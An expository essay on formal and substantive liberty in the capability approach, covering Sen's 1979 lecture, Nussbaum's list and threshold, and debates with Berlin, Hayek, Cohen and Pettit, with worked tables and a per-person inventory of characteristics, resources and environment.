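# Formal and substantive liberty: how personal characteristics, resources and environment determine what people can do

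## What a right on paper leaves out

You have formal liberty to do something when no law forbids it and nobody stops you. You have substantive liberty when you are able to do it if you choose to. The capability approach, a way of judging people's lives and societies, starts from this difference. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the approach in 1979, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later took it up and changed it. Those who use it look at what people are able to do and be, rather than at income or how satisfied people feel, as other economists and philosophers do.

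A citizen may have the right to vote, and nobody may hinder her at the polling station, yet she cannot vote if the nearest station is 200 kilometres away and she has no car or other transport. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives this example and a second, in which a citizen lives close to the station but still has no real freedom to vote, either because her society does not let women vote or because she risks bodily harm if she tries.

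The woman whom the law bars lacks formal liberty too. The woman under threat has a legal right, but somebody means to stop her from using it, so she has only a right on paper, which is less than even formal liberty. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, points to women in many nations who have a nominal right to take part in politics but may face violence merely for leaving the house. Robeyns (2017), in *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, mentions countries where girls have the same formal access to school as boys but run a high risk of rape on the way, or find no sanitary provision when they arrive.

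Nussbaum concludes that a government has secured a right only when people are able to exercise it, which takes material and institutional support as well as freedom from state interference. She contrasts the American and Indian constitutions. The American one mostly lists what the state may not do ("Congress shall make no law"), which leaves it unclear whether obstacles created by private people or the market violate anyone's rights. The Indian one says that all citizens shall have the right to speak, assemble and associate, and its readers have usually taken this to cover private obstacles too. Some philosophers would disagree with her about a voter who can't afford the bus fare to a distant polling place, because they hold that such a person lacks the means to vote but not the liberty.

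### Functioning, capability, capability set

A functioning is something a person does or is, such as reading, being well fed or taking part in public life. It need not be strenuous. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum (2011) includes lying peacefully in the grass. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not the person takes it up, so "capability" and "substantive liberty" mean the same thing. A woman who lives near a polling station and faces no threats, but chooses not to vote, has the capability to vote without the functioning.

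Sen's standard example of why both ideas are needed is hunger. A person who fasts and a person who starves may be in the same nutritional state, and so have the same functioning, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Recording only what they had eaten would leave out the most important fact about their situations.

A capability set is all the combinations of functionings open to a person, of which she can live one. The word "combinations" matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a poor single parent, with few skills, in a society without decent social provision. This parent can take a job whose hours and commute will pay for the family's food. This parent can also stay at home and give the children the care they need. Each is a real option and the pair is not, so a list of opportunities, ticked off singly, would make the parent look much freer than he or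 she is. (In Sen's early writings "capability" in the singular means this whole set. Robeyns notes that most later authors speak of a person's many capabilities, and that Sen came to use the word both ways.)

What is in the set depends on three components, which Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Envisioning Communities*, set out in the course of asking when an AI project does social good:

- Personal characteristics are what belongs to the person: body, health, skills, knowledge and traits.
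- Accessible resources are the goods, money, services and information the person can obtain and use.
- The environment is the material and social setting, from climate and roads to laws, norms and other people's conduct.

Personal characteristics, resources and environment jointly determine whether a person can use a right. A voter who lives far from her polling station could get there if she had a car, if a bus ran there, or if the station were nearer. But the bus would not help her if she used a wheelchair and the bus had steps.

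### Sen's argument in 1979

The argument for looking at capabilities goes back to *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979), a lecture given at Stanford on 22 May 1979. Most moral theories require equality of something, and Sen asked what it should be. He applied the main answers of the time to the case of a person who has a disability and the same income as everyone else.

A person who needs a wheelchair can do less than someone with the same income who doesn't need one. They may have to spend part of their income on the wheelchair, while others can spend all of theirs on what they want from life. Even with the wheelchair, they still can't get into some places.

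A utilitarian judges a distribution by the total of utility, meaning pleasure or satisfied desire, that it produces. To get the largest total from a fixed amount of income, one keeps moving money towards whoever gains more from the next unit, and stops when the next unit would add the same for everybody. Now suppose that the disabled person gets half as much utility from any given income as somebody else, whom Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard". The next unit then does more good, by this measure, in the hands of the pleasure-wizard. So the disabled person ends up worse off twice over, with less utility from each income and with a smaller income as well. (The Stanford Encyclopedia's retelling makes the disabled person the pleasure-wizard. In the lecture it is the other one.)

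Sen accepted that some people who are worse off gain more satisfaction than others from an extra unit of money, and that a utilitarian would then favour them. But some gain less, and a utilitarian would add to their disadvantage by favouring others. The objection requires only that being worse off should carry some weight of its own, not that need should always take priority over efficiency.

Trying to make people equally satisfied, instead of maximizing total satisfaction, can still overlook a disabled person's needs. It does give a less satisfied disabled person more money until they are as satisfied as others. But a disabled person who is cheerful by temperament, expects little, or looks forward to a religious reward after death may already be as satisfied as anyone else. A measure of satisfaction then shows no need, even though the person still can't get up the stairs. Sen later gave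 this point much more emphasis, writing about servants, landless labourers and subjugated wives who come to terms with their lot because they have to.

The rules diverge in an invented example where two people share 100 units of income. The pleasure-wizard's satisfaction is the square root of their income. The disabled person's is half the square root of theirs, plus a fixed amount from cheerfulness. That amount is set so that the two are equally satisfied when they split the money evenly.

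| Rule | Disabled person's income | The same, if cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total satisfaction | 20 | 20 |
| Equal satisfaction | 80 | 50 |
| Equal income | 50 | 50 |

Under the utilitarian rule, the disabled person ends up with a quarter of the other person's satisfaction, compared with half under an even split. In the right-hand column, no rule gives the cheerful person more than an even share. Anyone who still thinks this person has a claim to extra help needs another reason for it.

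John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) was the leading alternative to utilitarianism, proposed to compare people by their "primary goods": rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect, which any rational person is supposed to want whatever else they want. He held that inequalities in income and wealth are acceptable only if they benefit those who have least, as measured by an index of these goods. Amartya Sen granted that this approach has an advantage, since a person who needs champagne and caviar to feel as content as others do with a sandwich and beer gets no extra money for it. But a disabled person with the same rights and income as everyone else gets no extra either, because by Rawls's index they are no worse off.

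Rawls defended leaving such cases aside by arguing that hard cases can distract our moral perception, because they make us think of people distant from us whose fate arouses pity and anxiety. Sen replied that hard cases exist, and that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He added that the problem extends beyond hard cases, because people's needs differ with health, climate, place, working conditions, temperament and even body size, since a large person needs more food and cloth. I find this second reply more damaging because it applies to everyone.

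Sen traced this omission to a deeper error, which he called fetishism. Rawls treats goods as advantages in themselves, when advantage is a relation between goods and a person. Income matters for what it lets somebody do. Utilitarians consider what goods do for people, but they measure it by people's mental reactions. Sen proposed a measure between the two, what goods enable people to do. He spoke of "basic capabilities", such as the ability to move about, meet one's nutritional needs, have clothes and shelter, and take part in community life. On this view, the equality worth having is "basic capability equality". The cheerful wheelchair user has a claim because he or she can't move about, regardless of wealth or mood.

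Rawls and other liberals argued that a state that hands out general-purpose goods leaves people to decide for themselves what a good life is, whereas a state that assesses what people can do and be must first decide which doings and beings matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives Sen's reply that people differ so much in what they can make of the same goods that an equal share is not neutral either. Two people with the same idea of a good life and the same resources may have quite different chances of living it. This answers the claim that equal resources are fairer, but the liberals' worry about who should choose the doings and beings remains.

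Sen claimed less in the lecture than its reputation might suggest. He offered basic capability equality as a partial guide to the part of morality concerned with equality, admitted that weighing capabilities against each other would be hard, and expected the weights to vary between societies. He added that his case against the other theories would stand even if one rejected his replacement. But that case depends on judging that the disabled person in his example, who is contented and has an average income, should still get help. Nothing in the lecture would force someone who doesn't share that judgement to change their mind.

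### How Nussbaum joined and altered the approach

Sen developed the idea through the 1980s and 1990s, and it soon influenced policy. In 1990 he and the economist Mahbub ul Haq developed the Human Development Index for the United Nations Development Programme, which gives equal weight to length of life, schooling and income per head. Sen thought the index crude, but ul Haq persuaded him that only a single number could compete with gross domestic product for attention. Figures from the 2010 Human Development Report, reproduced in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, show why income alone is an inadequate measure. South Africa had a higher income per head than the Philippines ($9,812 compared with $4,002) but a much lower life expectancy (52 years compared with 72.3). These figures are national averages of what people achieved, so they are only indirect evidence of people's capabilities.

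In *Feminism and International Development*, the introduction to her *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum dates her part in the capability approach to 1986, when she began to work with Sen at the World Institute for Development Economics Research. They discovered that the ideas she had been pursuing in Aristotle closely resembled his in economics. She accepted his arguments for comparing people by their capabilities, but also wanted principles that citizens could demand of their governments. She therefore added a list of central capabilities and a threshold, the minimum level of each that a just society owes to everyone. Sen has declined to draw up such a list, preferring to leave the choice to public discussion. With his version, one can say that people in a district are able to do more than they were ten years ago, but one needs a threshold to say that they are still able to do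 too little.

Nussbaum also distinguished internal from combined capabilities. Internal capabilities are a person's developed abilities, such as skill in arguing about politics. Combined capabilities are those abilities together with the conditions for using them, and this is what "capability" without an adjective usually means. A government that educates its citizens but represses their speech produces the internal capability and blocks the combined one. The phrase "basic capability" has two meanings. Nussbaum uses it for the inborn faculties that make later training possible, while Sen, as Robeyns explains, uses it in his later writings for the ability to reach a minimum level of crucial functionings and so escape poverty.

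To judge what people can really do, and whether a technology has enlarged or reduced it, one has to take these steps in order:

1. Decide whether a person who lacks the means to do something lacks the freedom to do it.
2. List the person's characteristics, the resources within reach and the relevant features of the environment.
3. Work out which combinations of functionings these leave open.
4. Choose which abilities count, and compare the set with another person's or with the same person's at another time.
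5. Find out what people could have done, since records mostly show only what they did.
6. Trace a technology's effects through each of the three components.
7. Do the same for an AI system, where one is in question.
8. Settle how much the result establishes, and what it leaves open.

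## Deciding whether lacking the means is lacking the freedom

Philosophers disagree about whether a voter who can't pay the bus fare to a distant polling station lacks the freedom to vote or only the means. Anyone assessing what people can do has to take a position on this first, because it determines which obstacles they record.

*Grounding Equal Freedom* (Carter, 2021) explains the philosopher Gerald MacCallum's 1967 analysis, in which every claim about freedom relates a person, some obstacles, and something the person might do or become. The disagreement is about which obstacles count, not about who the voter is or what she wants to do. Some philosophers count only those that other people put in her way, while others also count a lack of money or a broken leg.

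### Berlin and Hayek on interference

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1958) made the best-known case for counting only interference by other people as a loss of freedom. You have this "negative" freedom, as he called it, to the degree that no human being interferes with what you could otherwise do. Somebody who can't jump ten feet into the air, or can't read because they are blind, hasn't lost any of it, since it would be odd to say that anyone had coerced them.

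Poverty is a harder case. Berlin acknowledged that no law forbids a poor man to buy a loaf of bread, travel round the world or go to court, yet he seems as little free to do these things as if a law did forbid them. Berlin answered that it depends on why the man is poor. If his poverty were like a disease, it would no more take away his freedom than lameness does. People call him unfree because they believe that others have arranged things, intentionally or not, so that he can't get enough money. Calling a poor man unfree therefore relies on a theory about the causes of poverty, and someone who rejects that theory should say only that he is poor.

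Berlin wanted poor people to have help. In an introduction added in 1969, he wrote that liberty is worth nothing to a man too poor, too ignorant or too feeble to use it. He thought schooling, health and a decent standard of living were different from liberty, but that this did not weaken the duty to provide them.

Berlin kept liberty apart from these other goods partly because he feared how rulers use a wider idea of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* defines "positive" liberty as acting to take control of one's life and realize one's fundamental purposes. Under this definition, a ruler can claim to know people's purposes better than they do, force them to pursue those purposes, and tell them that they are now free. Carter recalls his father finding an East German dictionary that defined freedom as "the recognition of necessity". Berlin accepted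 that it may sometimes be right to coerce people for their own good, but he objected to pretending that this isn't coercion. The danger Berlin saw is real, but it comes from telling people what they really want, and paying a voter's bus fare doesn't require that.

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek defined liberty more narrowly, as the absence of coercion. Someone coerces you by controlling your circumstances so that, to avoid something worse, you serve their ends instead of your own. By this definition, a courtier who lives in luxury but must obey his prince's every order may be less free than a poor peasant, and a penniless vagabond is freer than a conscript with regular meals. Because this kind of freedom depends on whether you choose among your options yourself, not on how many you have, Hayek accepted that a free person may be free to starve.

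Hayek wanted separate words for liberty and wealth so that people could see when they were trading one for the other. If "liberty" covers both, a government can take away people's control over their own lives, raise their incomes, and claim that liberty has increased on balance. Hayek thought the two could not be weighed together this way because they have only the word in common. He blamed the American philosopher John Dewey, among others, for teaching that liberty is "effective power to do specific things". Hayek's warning is a good reason to record coercion and poverty separately, but not a reason to leave poverty out.

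Hayek's own examples also show how hard it is to distinguish poverty from coercion. Suppose that people settle at an oasis, one of its two springs dries up, and the owner of the other can demand whatever he likes for water. Hayek calls this coercion. But he says that nobody coerces a worker who takes a distasteful job at a very low wage because his family would otherwise starve, even if only one man is willing to employ him. His reason is that nobody brought about the worker's predicament in order to make him serve them, but the spring owner did not dry up the other spring either.

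Hayek could say that the owner exploits the shortage to get his way. A sole employer can do that too. Hayek admits that a manager in a mining town may be a tyrant, and that employers may be able to coerce people when unemployment is acute, though he expects such cases to be rare in a prosperous, competitive society. So even by his definition, we can't tell whether poor people are free without finding out how many employers and suppliers they could turn to.

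### Steiner and Carter on measuring freedom

Politicians and philosophers often say that one society is freer than another, usually without explaining how they would measure freedom. Hillel Steiner, a political philosopher at Manchester, and Ian Carter, who went there to study with him, tried to work out how to do so. Both hold what Carter calls a "pure negative" view, on which only physical impediments to action reduce freedom. Steiner also requires that other people make the action impossible. When Carter was ten, his father took him to the border between East and West Germany and told him that if he walked on across the grass, the soldier in the tower would shout and then shoot. Carter connects that memory with his interest in the physical side of freedom.

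Steiner proposed to measure a person's freedom as a fraction:

freedom = F ÷ (F + U)

F is the number of actions a person is free to do, and U is the number that other people prevent. If someone is free to do 60 things and others prevent 20, F ÷ (F + U) is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. If the government then lifts a ban on ten of the 20, the figure rises to 70 ÷ 80, or 0.875. A sprained ankle adds nothing to U, because nobody has prevented the person from acting.

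Threats look like a problem for this view. A robber who says "your money or your life" leaves his victim physically able to keep the money or to stay alive, but not both. Carter therefore counts the sets of actions that a person could perform together, much as Sen treats a capability set as a set of combinations.

Critics object that nobody can count actions, or that the count would give absurd results. In 1979 the philosopher Charles Taylor compared Britain with communist Albania, which had banned religion but had very few traffic lights. If one counts how often the state stops people from doing something, Albania might rank as freer. A defender of measurement can reply that a state has to watch, confine and punish people to suppress a religion, which prevents much more than churchgoing. That may be true of Albania, but most people would think the ban on religion worse than the traffic lights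 without counting, because they care more about worship than about crossing a junction without stopping.

Carter thinks the effort is worthwhile because liberals use freedom as a standard in its own right. They ask whether a policy makes people freer, and they can't do so if they have already defined freedom as respect for property or as well-being. He says many right-wing libertarians make this mistake when they treat enforcing property rights under the present distribution as promoting freedom. A fence that protects a landowner's field also stops everybody else from walking there.

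### Rawls on the worth of liberty

Rawls agreed with Berlin that poverty leaves liberty intact, but he added an account of what society owes to people who can't make much use of their liberty. In *A Theory of Justice* he distinguished liberty, which all citizens have equally when they have the same rights, from the worth of liberty, which depends on what each can achieve with those rights. Someone with more money, education or authority gets more out of the same freedom of speech.

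Rawls needed the distinction because he wanted different rules for rights and for incomes. He thought everyone should have the same rights to vote, speak and worship, and that no government should take these away in return for higher pay. His rule for incomes allows some people to have more than others. If means were part of liberty, equal liberty would require equal incomes. One could avoid that conclusion by allowing liberty to be unequal, but then the equal right to vote would lose its protection too. Rawls thought that people who have least still gain from his arrangement, because they could do even less with their rights if society forbade the inequalities that benefit them.

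Rawls made one exception, for the political liberties. He held that these must have roughly equal worth, so that poor citizens get a fair chance to hold office and influence elections. He could therefore say that a voter who can't afford the bus fare to the polls has a serious complaint, even though in his view poverty leaves her with the same liberty as everyone else.

### Cohen and the traveller without a ticket

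G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher who had been Berlin's pupil and friend, thought that Berlin and Rawls had conceded too much. Cohen, in *Freedom and Money*, which grew out of a memorial lecture for Berlin in 1998, sets out an argument that right-wing writers use against redistribution:

1. Interference by other people reduces freedom, and lack of means does not.
2. Someone who lacks money lacks means, but does not suffer interference.
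3. So poverty does not reduce freedom.
4. The primary task of government is to protect freedom.
5. So the relief of poverty is no part of that task.

Berlin and Rawls accept that poverty does not reduce freedom, but deny that governments should put protecting freedom above relieving poverty. Cohen grants, for the sake of argument, that only interference reduces freedom, but argues that people who lack money do suffer interference.

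Cohen's example is a woman who is too poor to visit her sister in Glasgow. She is able-bodied and could walk to the platform and board the train, but the staff would stop her on the way or put her off. Similarly, a woman with no money can pick up a sweater in a department store and carry it as far as the door, where somebody will take it back. In both cases, money would make the staff stand aside. Because money's purpose is to remove this kind of obstruction, Cohen refuses to class it with strength or intelligence, which only sometimes get people past one.

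G. A. Cohen imagines a society with no money, where the state owns everything and issues tickets that list what each person may do. One ticket lets you plough a certain field, and another lets you go to the opera. If you try to do something your tickets don't list, armed force stops you. Everyone would agree that these tickets determine what people are free to do. A sum of money works like a very general ticket that lets you choose any one of a huge number of combinations of purchases.

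The comparison isn't exact, since a shopkeeper may refuse a customer or give the sweater away. Cohen answers by supposing that the state's officials have a little discretion too. They might sometimes admit someone without a ticket or turn away someone with one, but the tickets would still largely determine who can do what.

Late in life, Berlin said that a poor man is free to rent a room in an expensive hotel but lacks the means to use this freedom. In his view, if the economic system has kept the man from earning more, the man has lost the freedom to earn money, not the freedom to rent the room. Cohen's comparison of two airline passengers makes this hard to accept. One has no passport and the other has no ticket, and somebody stops each of them from boarding. Berlin would have to say that only the passenger without a passport is unfree to board. Cohen finds a similar difficulty in Rawls,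 who wrote that vague laws restrict liberty by making people afraid to use it. If fear of using a liberty restricts it, surely being unable to use it does too.

A follower of Hayek could answer that the ticket rule is general and well known, and that the woman can avoid trouble by staying off the train. Hayek held that such laws are no more coercive than natural obstacles. But a law forbidding everybody to visit Glasgow would also be general, well known and easy to obey, and it would plainly make people less free.

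Other defenders of property say that only a violation of someone's rights counts as interference, so staff who rightfully put her off the train don't reduce her freedom. Cohen points out that they can then no longer justify private property by appealing to freedom, because they have to know who owns what before they can say who is free.

Cohen's argument succeeds, but it covers only lack of money. He says himself that a limp is not interference. In the sense of freedom that he borrows from his opponents, a paralysed man is free to walk across a square if nobody would stop him were he able to walk. Cohen therefore criticizes Berlin for putting "too poor", "too ignorant" and "too feeble" in one list. The wheelchair user in Sen's lecture, who has an average income and meets a flight of steps, gets no help from the example of the train, since nobody is standing at the top to turn them back. (Cohen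 wrote a separate paper to show that lack of ability can reduce freedom too, but it needed a separate argument.)

The argument also affects what belongs under "formal liberty". No law forbids the woman to be in Glasgow, but the railway staff would stop her from taking the train, so she lacks even the formal liberty to travel that way. If she could walk there and nobody would stop her, she has the formal liberty to go on foot.

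### Van Parijs and Sen on means and ability

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs counts means and ability as part of freedom. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he says people are formally free when they own themselves and have secure rights, and really free when they also have the means to do whatever they might want to do. He writes "might want" because otherwise people could be made freer by persuading them to want less. He gives priority to those with the fewest opportunities, and concludes that everybody should receive the highest unconditional income the economy can sustain.

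Cash alone is not enough for someone with a severe disability. Van Parijs would give such a person extra resources as long as everyone, whatever their idea of a good life, would prefer another person's talents and health to the disabled person's. This rule can end that help too early, because it no longer justifies extra resources if even one person with unusual tastes would sincerely prefer the disabled person's situation.

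An exchange between Cohen and Jonathan Wolff supports the wider view of freedom. Wolff proposed using "liberty" for being permitted to do something and "freedom" for having a real possibility of doing it. He offered reasons to value a permission that you can't use. You may enjoy living among people who behave in different ways, you may be glad that your friends can use the permission, or you may be able to use it yourself one day. Cohen replied that these are all reasons to value somebody's real possibilities, now or later.

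He did see one reason to care about the permission itself. He had no wish to visit Australia and supposed that he could never afford to, but he would still take it as an insult if a state forbade him to go. So a record of what people are able to do would be incomplete without what the law forbids them.

Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, defends calling such an ability a freedom. The political philosopher Susan Okin had objected that he stretches the word to cover everything of central value to human beings, including health and nourishment. Sen answered that he applies it only to the opportunity to be well nourished, not to nourishment itself. Gandhi still had that opportunity while fasting in protest against British rule.

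Distinguishing between having something and being able to have it resolves Okin's example but not Hayek's objection, because Hayek knew the difference and denied that being able to have something should count as liberty.

Using one word for so much has a practical drawback. Brune (2018), in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?*, notes that writers on capabilities use the term for both an ability inside the person and an opportunity outside, and that the two can vary separately. One person may have good building materials but not know how to build, while a skilled bricklayer in a Manila slum has only plastic sheeting and corrugated metal. Neither can put up a sound house. It is true that both lack substantive liberty, but that description doesn't distinguish the person who needs training from the one who needs materials.

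### Being able to do something and being made to do it

Sen thinks capability covers only part of freedom. He distinguishes an opportunity aspect, what a person can achieve, from a process aspect, whether the person chooses without being forced. His example is a woman called Natasha who decides to go out for the evening. Going out is safe, and she has thought it over.

Suppose a woman would choose to go out, but some self-appointed guardians of society think this unseemly and force her to stay at home. They violate the process aspect of her freedom by taking the decision away from her, and the opportunity aspect by making her do something she would not have chosen. Suppose instead that they order her to go out. She does what she would have done anyway, but they have still violated the process aspect. They may also have reduced her opportunity, since she may value having alternatives and choosing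 among them, but this loss is much smaller than if they had made her stay at home and polish other people's shoes.

Capability is a good guide to the opportunity aspect of freedom. Sen argues that it can't deal adequately with the process aspect, because capabilities describe how well placed individuals are, which isn't enough to judge whether the procedures were fair. If men and women get the same medical care, women tend to live longer. Someone who cared only about equalizing the capability to live long could therefore argue for giving men more care than women with the same illness. Sen thinks this would be unfair to women, and that the unfairness could outweigh the gain in equality. Similarly, a person has a right to a proper trial even if it would lead to the same sentence as an improper one.

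The judge has to record the process separately from capability. Adding "being able to choose for oneself" to the list of functionings would account for Natasha's case but not the patients'. The unfairness to the patients lies in how the hospital treats women compared with men, and no list of what an individual woman can do or be will include that comparison.

### Pettit on depending on a favour

Philip Pettit, an Irish philosopher, argues that people are free when nobody has unchecked power over them. In *Republicanism* (1997) he considers a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. In a 2001 article that he presented as a defence of Sen, Pettit applied the idea to capabilities. If you can do what you want only while somebody else remains well disposed, you have to flatter them and watch their moods. Pettit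 argued that a capability counts as freedom only if it does not depend on favour in this way.

Sen took up the point in *The Idea of Justice* (2009), where he described three situations of a disabled person who can't leave home without help:

- Nobody helps her, and she stays indoors.
- Helpers from a local social security scheme, or volunteers, come whenever she wants, and she goes wherever she likes.
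- She has well-paid servants who must obey her, and she goes wherever she likes.

Sen imagined a disabled woman who can leave her house only with help. She might have no help, helpers who come through the goodwill of others, or paid servants who must obey her. Sen argued that, on Pettit's view, she is free only with the servants, because the helpers depend on goodwill. She would then be as unfree with the helpers as with no help. Sen objected that this ignores the difference between staying indoors and being able to go out. He agreed that depending on goodwill is a real loss, and thought the idea of freedom could include both concerns.

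Sen is right that the difference matters, but his example with the helpers combines two arrangements. In one, the woman has a legal right to help and can complain to a court when nobody comes, so she isn't at anyone's mercy and Pettit could call her free. In the other, she relies on volunteers, who may stop coming. She can get out of the house today under either arrangement, so a record of what she can do today wouldn't show which one she has.

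Carter doubts that Pettit has found a new kind of freedom. Writers who share his doubts argue that negative freedom already accounts for domination. A woman who has to flatter her driver to get him to take her out can go out or speak her mind to him, but not both, so she has fewer combinations of actions open to her.

Christian List and Laura Valentini propose a view midway between the liberal and republican ones, which they call freedom as independence. *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"* (Carter and Shnayderman, 2018) argues against it. Any view of this kind faces the difficulty that a few neighbours could nearly always join forces to stop somebody from going out. If that possibility alone made people unfree, nobody would be free to do much. Anyone judging whether a person is free therefore needs to know how likely others are to withdraw their help and what would restrain them,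 whether they are volunteers, landlords or the provider of an AI system.

### How much of this is about a word

One way to test a dispute like this is to describe the cases without using "freedom" or "liberty" and see what people still disagree about. Everybody accepts that no law forbids the woman to go to Glasgow, that she could walk onto the train, that the staff would make her get off, and that they would let her stay if she had paid. Berlin and Cohen also agreed that governments should relieve poverty, so without those words they have very little left to dispute about her.

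Berlin and the right-wing writers agreed that poverty does not reduce freedom, but disagreed about whether the government's main task includes doing something about poverty. One therefore can't infer what people think others owe the poor from how they use the word "freedom". Rawls described his own distinction between liberty and its worth as "merely a definition".

Whether poverty counts as a lack of freedom matters to people who believe that governments should protect freedom before anything else. They must treat poverty as urgent if it reduces freedom, but may leave it to charity if it doesn't. Cohen hoped to persuade "floating voters" of this kind. He admitted that committed libertarians could keep all their policies and stop defending them in the name of freedom.

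Some disagreements would remain even without the word "freedom". They are about what people owe each other, and no definition of freedom could settle them. Hayek thought destitution affected a worker's freedom in the same way as a flood or fire, unless someone had brought it about to make the worker serve them. Otherwise, in his view, the worker may need help but can't complain of coercion. Sen holds that the disabled person in his lecture has a claim whether or not anybody caused the disability. Pettit would add that helping her isn't enough if the helper can stop at will.

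Cohen's conclusion does not imply that railways should let everyone travel without paying. A government can issue a passport to one person without taking one from somebody else, but a plane seat given to one passenger is not available to another, and abolishing tickets would not create more seats. Cohen concludes that where resources are limited, the real issue is how to distribute freedom.

### What to write down

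For each obstacle, the judge only needs to record where it comes from, who could remove it, and whether anyone used force or threatened to, without deciding whose definition of freedom is right. Readers who agree with Berlin can check whether other people are the source, and those who agree with Hayek can look for coercion. Readers who side with Sen will want the whole record, including cases where someone forced a person to do what that person would have done anyway.

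| Obstacle | Source | Who could remove it | Force or threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voter can't pay the bus fare | The fare and her low income | The bus company, the council, or anyone who pays for her | The driver would put her off if she boarded without paying |
| A wheelchair user meets steps at the polling station | The building and the person's impairment | Officials, by adding a ramp or choosing another building | None |
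| Men threaten women who try to vote | The men | The men themselves, or the police | Yes |
| A volunteer who drives a disabled voter may stop coming | Dependence on the volunteer's goodwill | A public service with a duty to drive her | None |
| Guardians order Natasha to go out | The guardians | The guardians, or a court | Yes, although she would have gone anyway |

The entries about who could remove an obstacle need regular revision because they depend on what people have learned to build and can afford. In his 1969 introduction, Berlin described a lack of freedom as a door that people close, or fail to open, through practices they could alter. A town with no money for a ramp and no other building to use can't alter the steps at its polling station. Once it has the money, the steps remain only because officials leave them there, and by Berlin's description the wheelchair user is then unfree.

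## Listing the three components

To judge what a person can do, and to notice later what has changed, one has to list everything the ability depends on: her personal characteristics, the resources she can obtain and use, and her environment. A list of obstacles, such as the steps at a polling station, leaves out whatever already helps her. For example, a voter whose neighbour drives her to the polls faces no obstacle today, but she could lose the ability to vote if the neighbour moved away.

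Bondi and colleagues cite Justine Johnstone for this division. In 2007 Johnstone urged specialists in the ethics of computing to adopt Sen's and Nussbaum's ideas. They mostly asked whether particular people had acted rightly, which doesn't help much with a problem like unequal access to computers, where perhaps nobody in particular has done wrong. Bondi and colleagues write that capabilities are "composed of" the three components, which is a little loose, because a person's ability to cycle to work depends on a road but doesn't contain it.

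### An inventory for one person

Suppose a dairy offers a job to Leila, a villager who lives six kilometres away. She would have to cycle there and back five days a week, starting next month.

| Component | In her favour | Against her |
|---|---|---|
| Personal characteristics | She is fit and sees well | She has never learned to ride |
| Accessible resources | Her brother will lend her his bicycle, and a cousin offers lessons | Her brother needs the bicycle on market days, and she can't afford another |
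| Environment | The road is flat, and no law forbids women to cycle | The road floods in the rainy season, and neighbours jeer at women who ride |

The table leaves out Leila's ability to read because she doesn't need it to cycle. It would include that ability if she wanted a driving licence.

The inventory starts from the ability and works back to what it requires. Someone who started from Leila's possessions might note the bicycle and stop there. In *Wellbeing, Freedom and Social Justice*, Robeyns gives another reason for this order. Money is the main means to some abilities, but others depend more on legal guarantees or on how people treat each other, and hardly any goods could count as the means to friendship or self-respect.

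How broadly to describe the ability is a matter of judgement. Robeyns thinks an assessment should normally concern general abilities, such as being able to travel, and leave it to the person whether to go to China or stay at home. But listing what "being able to travel" requires means having some journeys in mind. The trip to the dairy is a good start, and adding trips to the clinic and the market would show whether Leila has trouble getting about in general or only getting to this job.

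Most entries are easy to sort. Leila's fitness is a characteristic because she would keep it if she left the village with nothing. A bicycle is a resource because somebody could give it to her alone or take it from her alone. The road is part of the environment because nobody could raise it above the floods just for her.

Sorting the entries matters because different components call for different remedies. Robeyns describes a village with plenty of food where somebody still goes hungry. That person may have nothing to exchange for food (a lack of resources), no legal claim to it (a feature of the environment), or intestinal parasites that consume it first (a matter of health). A food parcel would help someone who has nothing to exchange, but someone with parasites would lose part of the food to them.

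Some evidence suggests that income alone is a poor guide to such differences. Robeyns reports a 1997 study in which Caterina Ruggeri Laderchi used a Chilean household survey to see who fell short in health, schooling and child nutrition. Income by itself did not significantly predict these shortfalls, and its effect depended on other features of the person, the household and the region. This was one survey in one country, but Robeyns cites many later studies that also found a gap between measures of income and measures of how people are doing.

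### Three other ways to divide the list

In *Development as Freedom* (1999), Sen gave five reasons why people with the same income may differ in what they get out of it:

- Personal differences, such as disability, illness, age and sex.
- Physical surroundings. Poor people in cold countries have to spend more on heating and clothes, for instance.
- Social conditions, including schools, crime, pollution and relations between neighbours.
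- The conventions of the community, which affect what people need in order to take part in its life.
- Sharing within the family, since a household's income may not reach all its members equally.

In this division, the personal differences on Sen's list count as characteristics, and surroundings, social conditions and conventions count as environment. Sharing within the family is harder to place. If a father spends most of the household's money on his sons, the daughter's small share is part of her resources, and the custom of favouring sons is part of her environment. Sen left income off the list because he was explaining why it isn't enough.

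Robeyns sorts conversion factors, which affect how much functioning a person gets from a resource, into personal, social and environmental ones. How much a bicycle helps someone get around depends on whether they are fit and have learned to ride (personal), whether custom allows women to cycle (social), and whether there are decent roads (environmental). A breastfeeding woman needs more food than other women to be well nourished, and people in a river delta need flood defences to be as safe at home as people in the mountains.

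Robeyns's "environmental" covers only the physical and built surroundings, while "environment" in the threefold division also covers laws, customs and other people's conduct. The threefold division also includes resources, which are not conversion factors because they are what the factors convert. A list of conversion factors alone would therefore not show that someone has no bicycle.

Separating physical from social conditions is useful because an engineer can mend a road but can't stop people from jeering. The line is hard to draw, though. Sen lists pollution among social conditions, while Robeyns lists it among physical ones. Putting both kinds of condition under a single heading means that whoever is judging doesn't have to choose between them.

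Nussbaum's basic, internal and combined capabilities don't correspond one-to-one to the three components. Basic capabilities (inborn faculties) and internal capabilities (developed abilities) are both personal characteristics, at different stages of development. A newborn's capacity for language is basic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that other people still have to foster it. A combined capability is the result of all three components together.

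If a government forbids a trained speaker to talk about politics, she has the internal capability for political speech but not the combined capability, and repealing the ban would let her speak. In *Creating Capabilities*, Nussbaum also describes the reverse, a country where people may criticize the government but have never learned to think critically or speak in public. They would need years of schooling to learn these skills.

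| Division | Personal characteristics | Accessible resources | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
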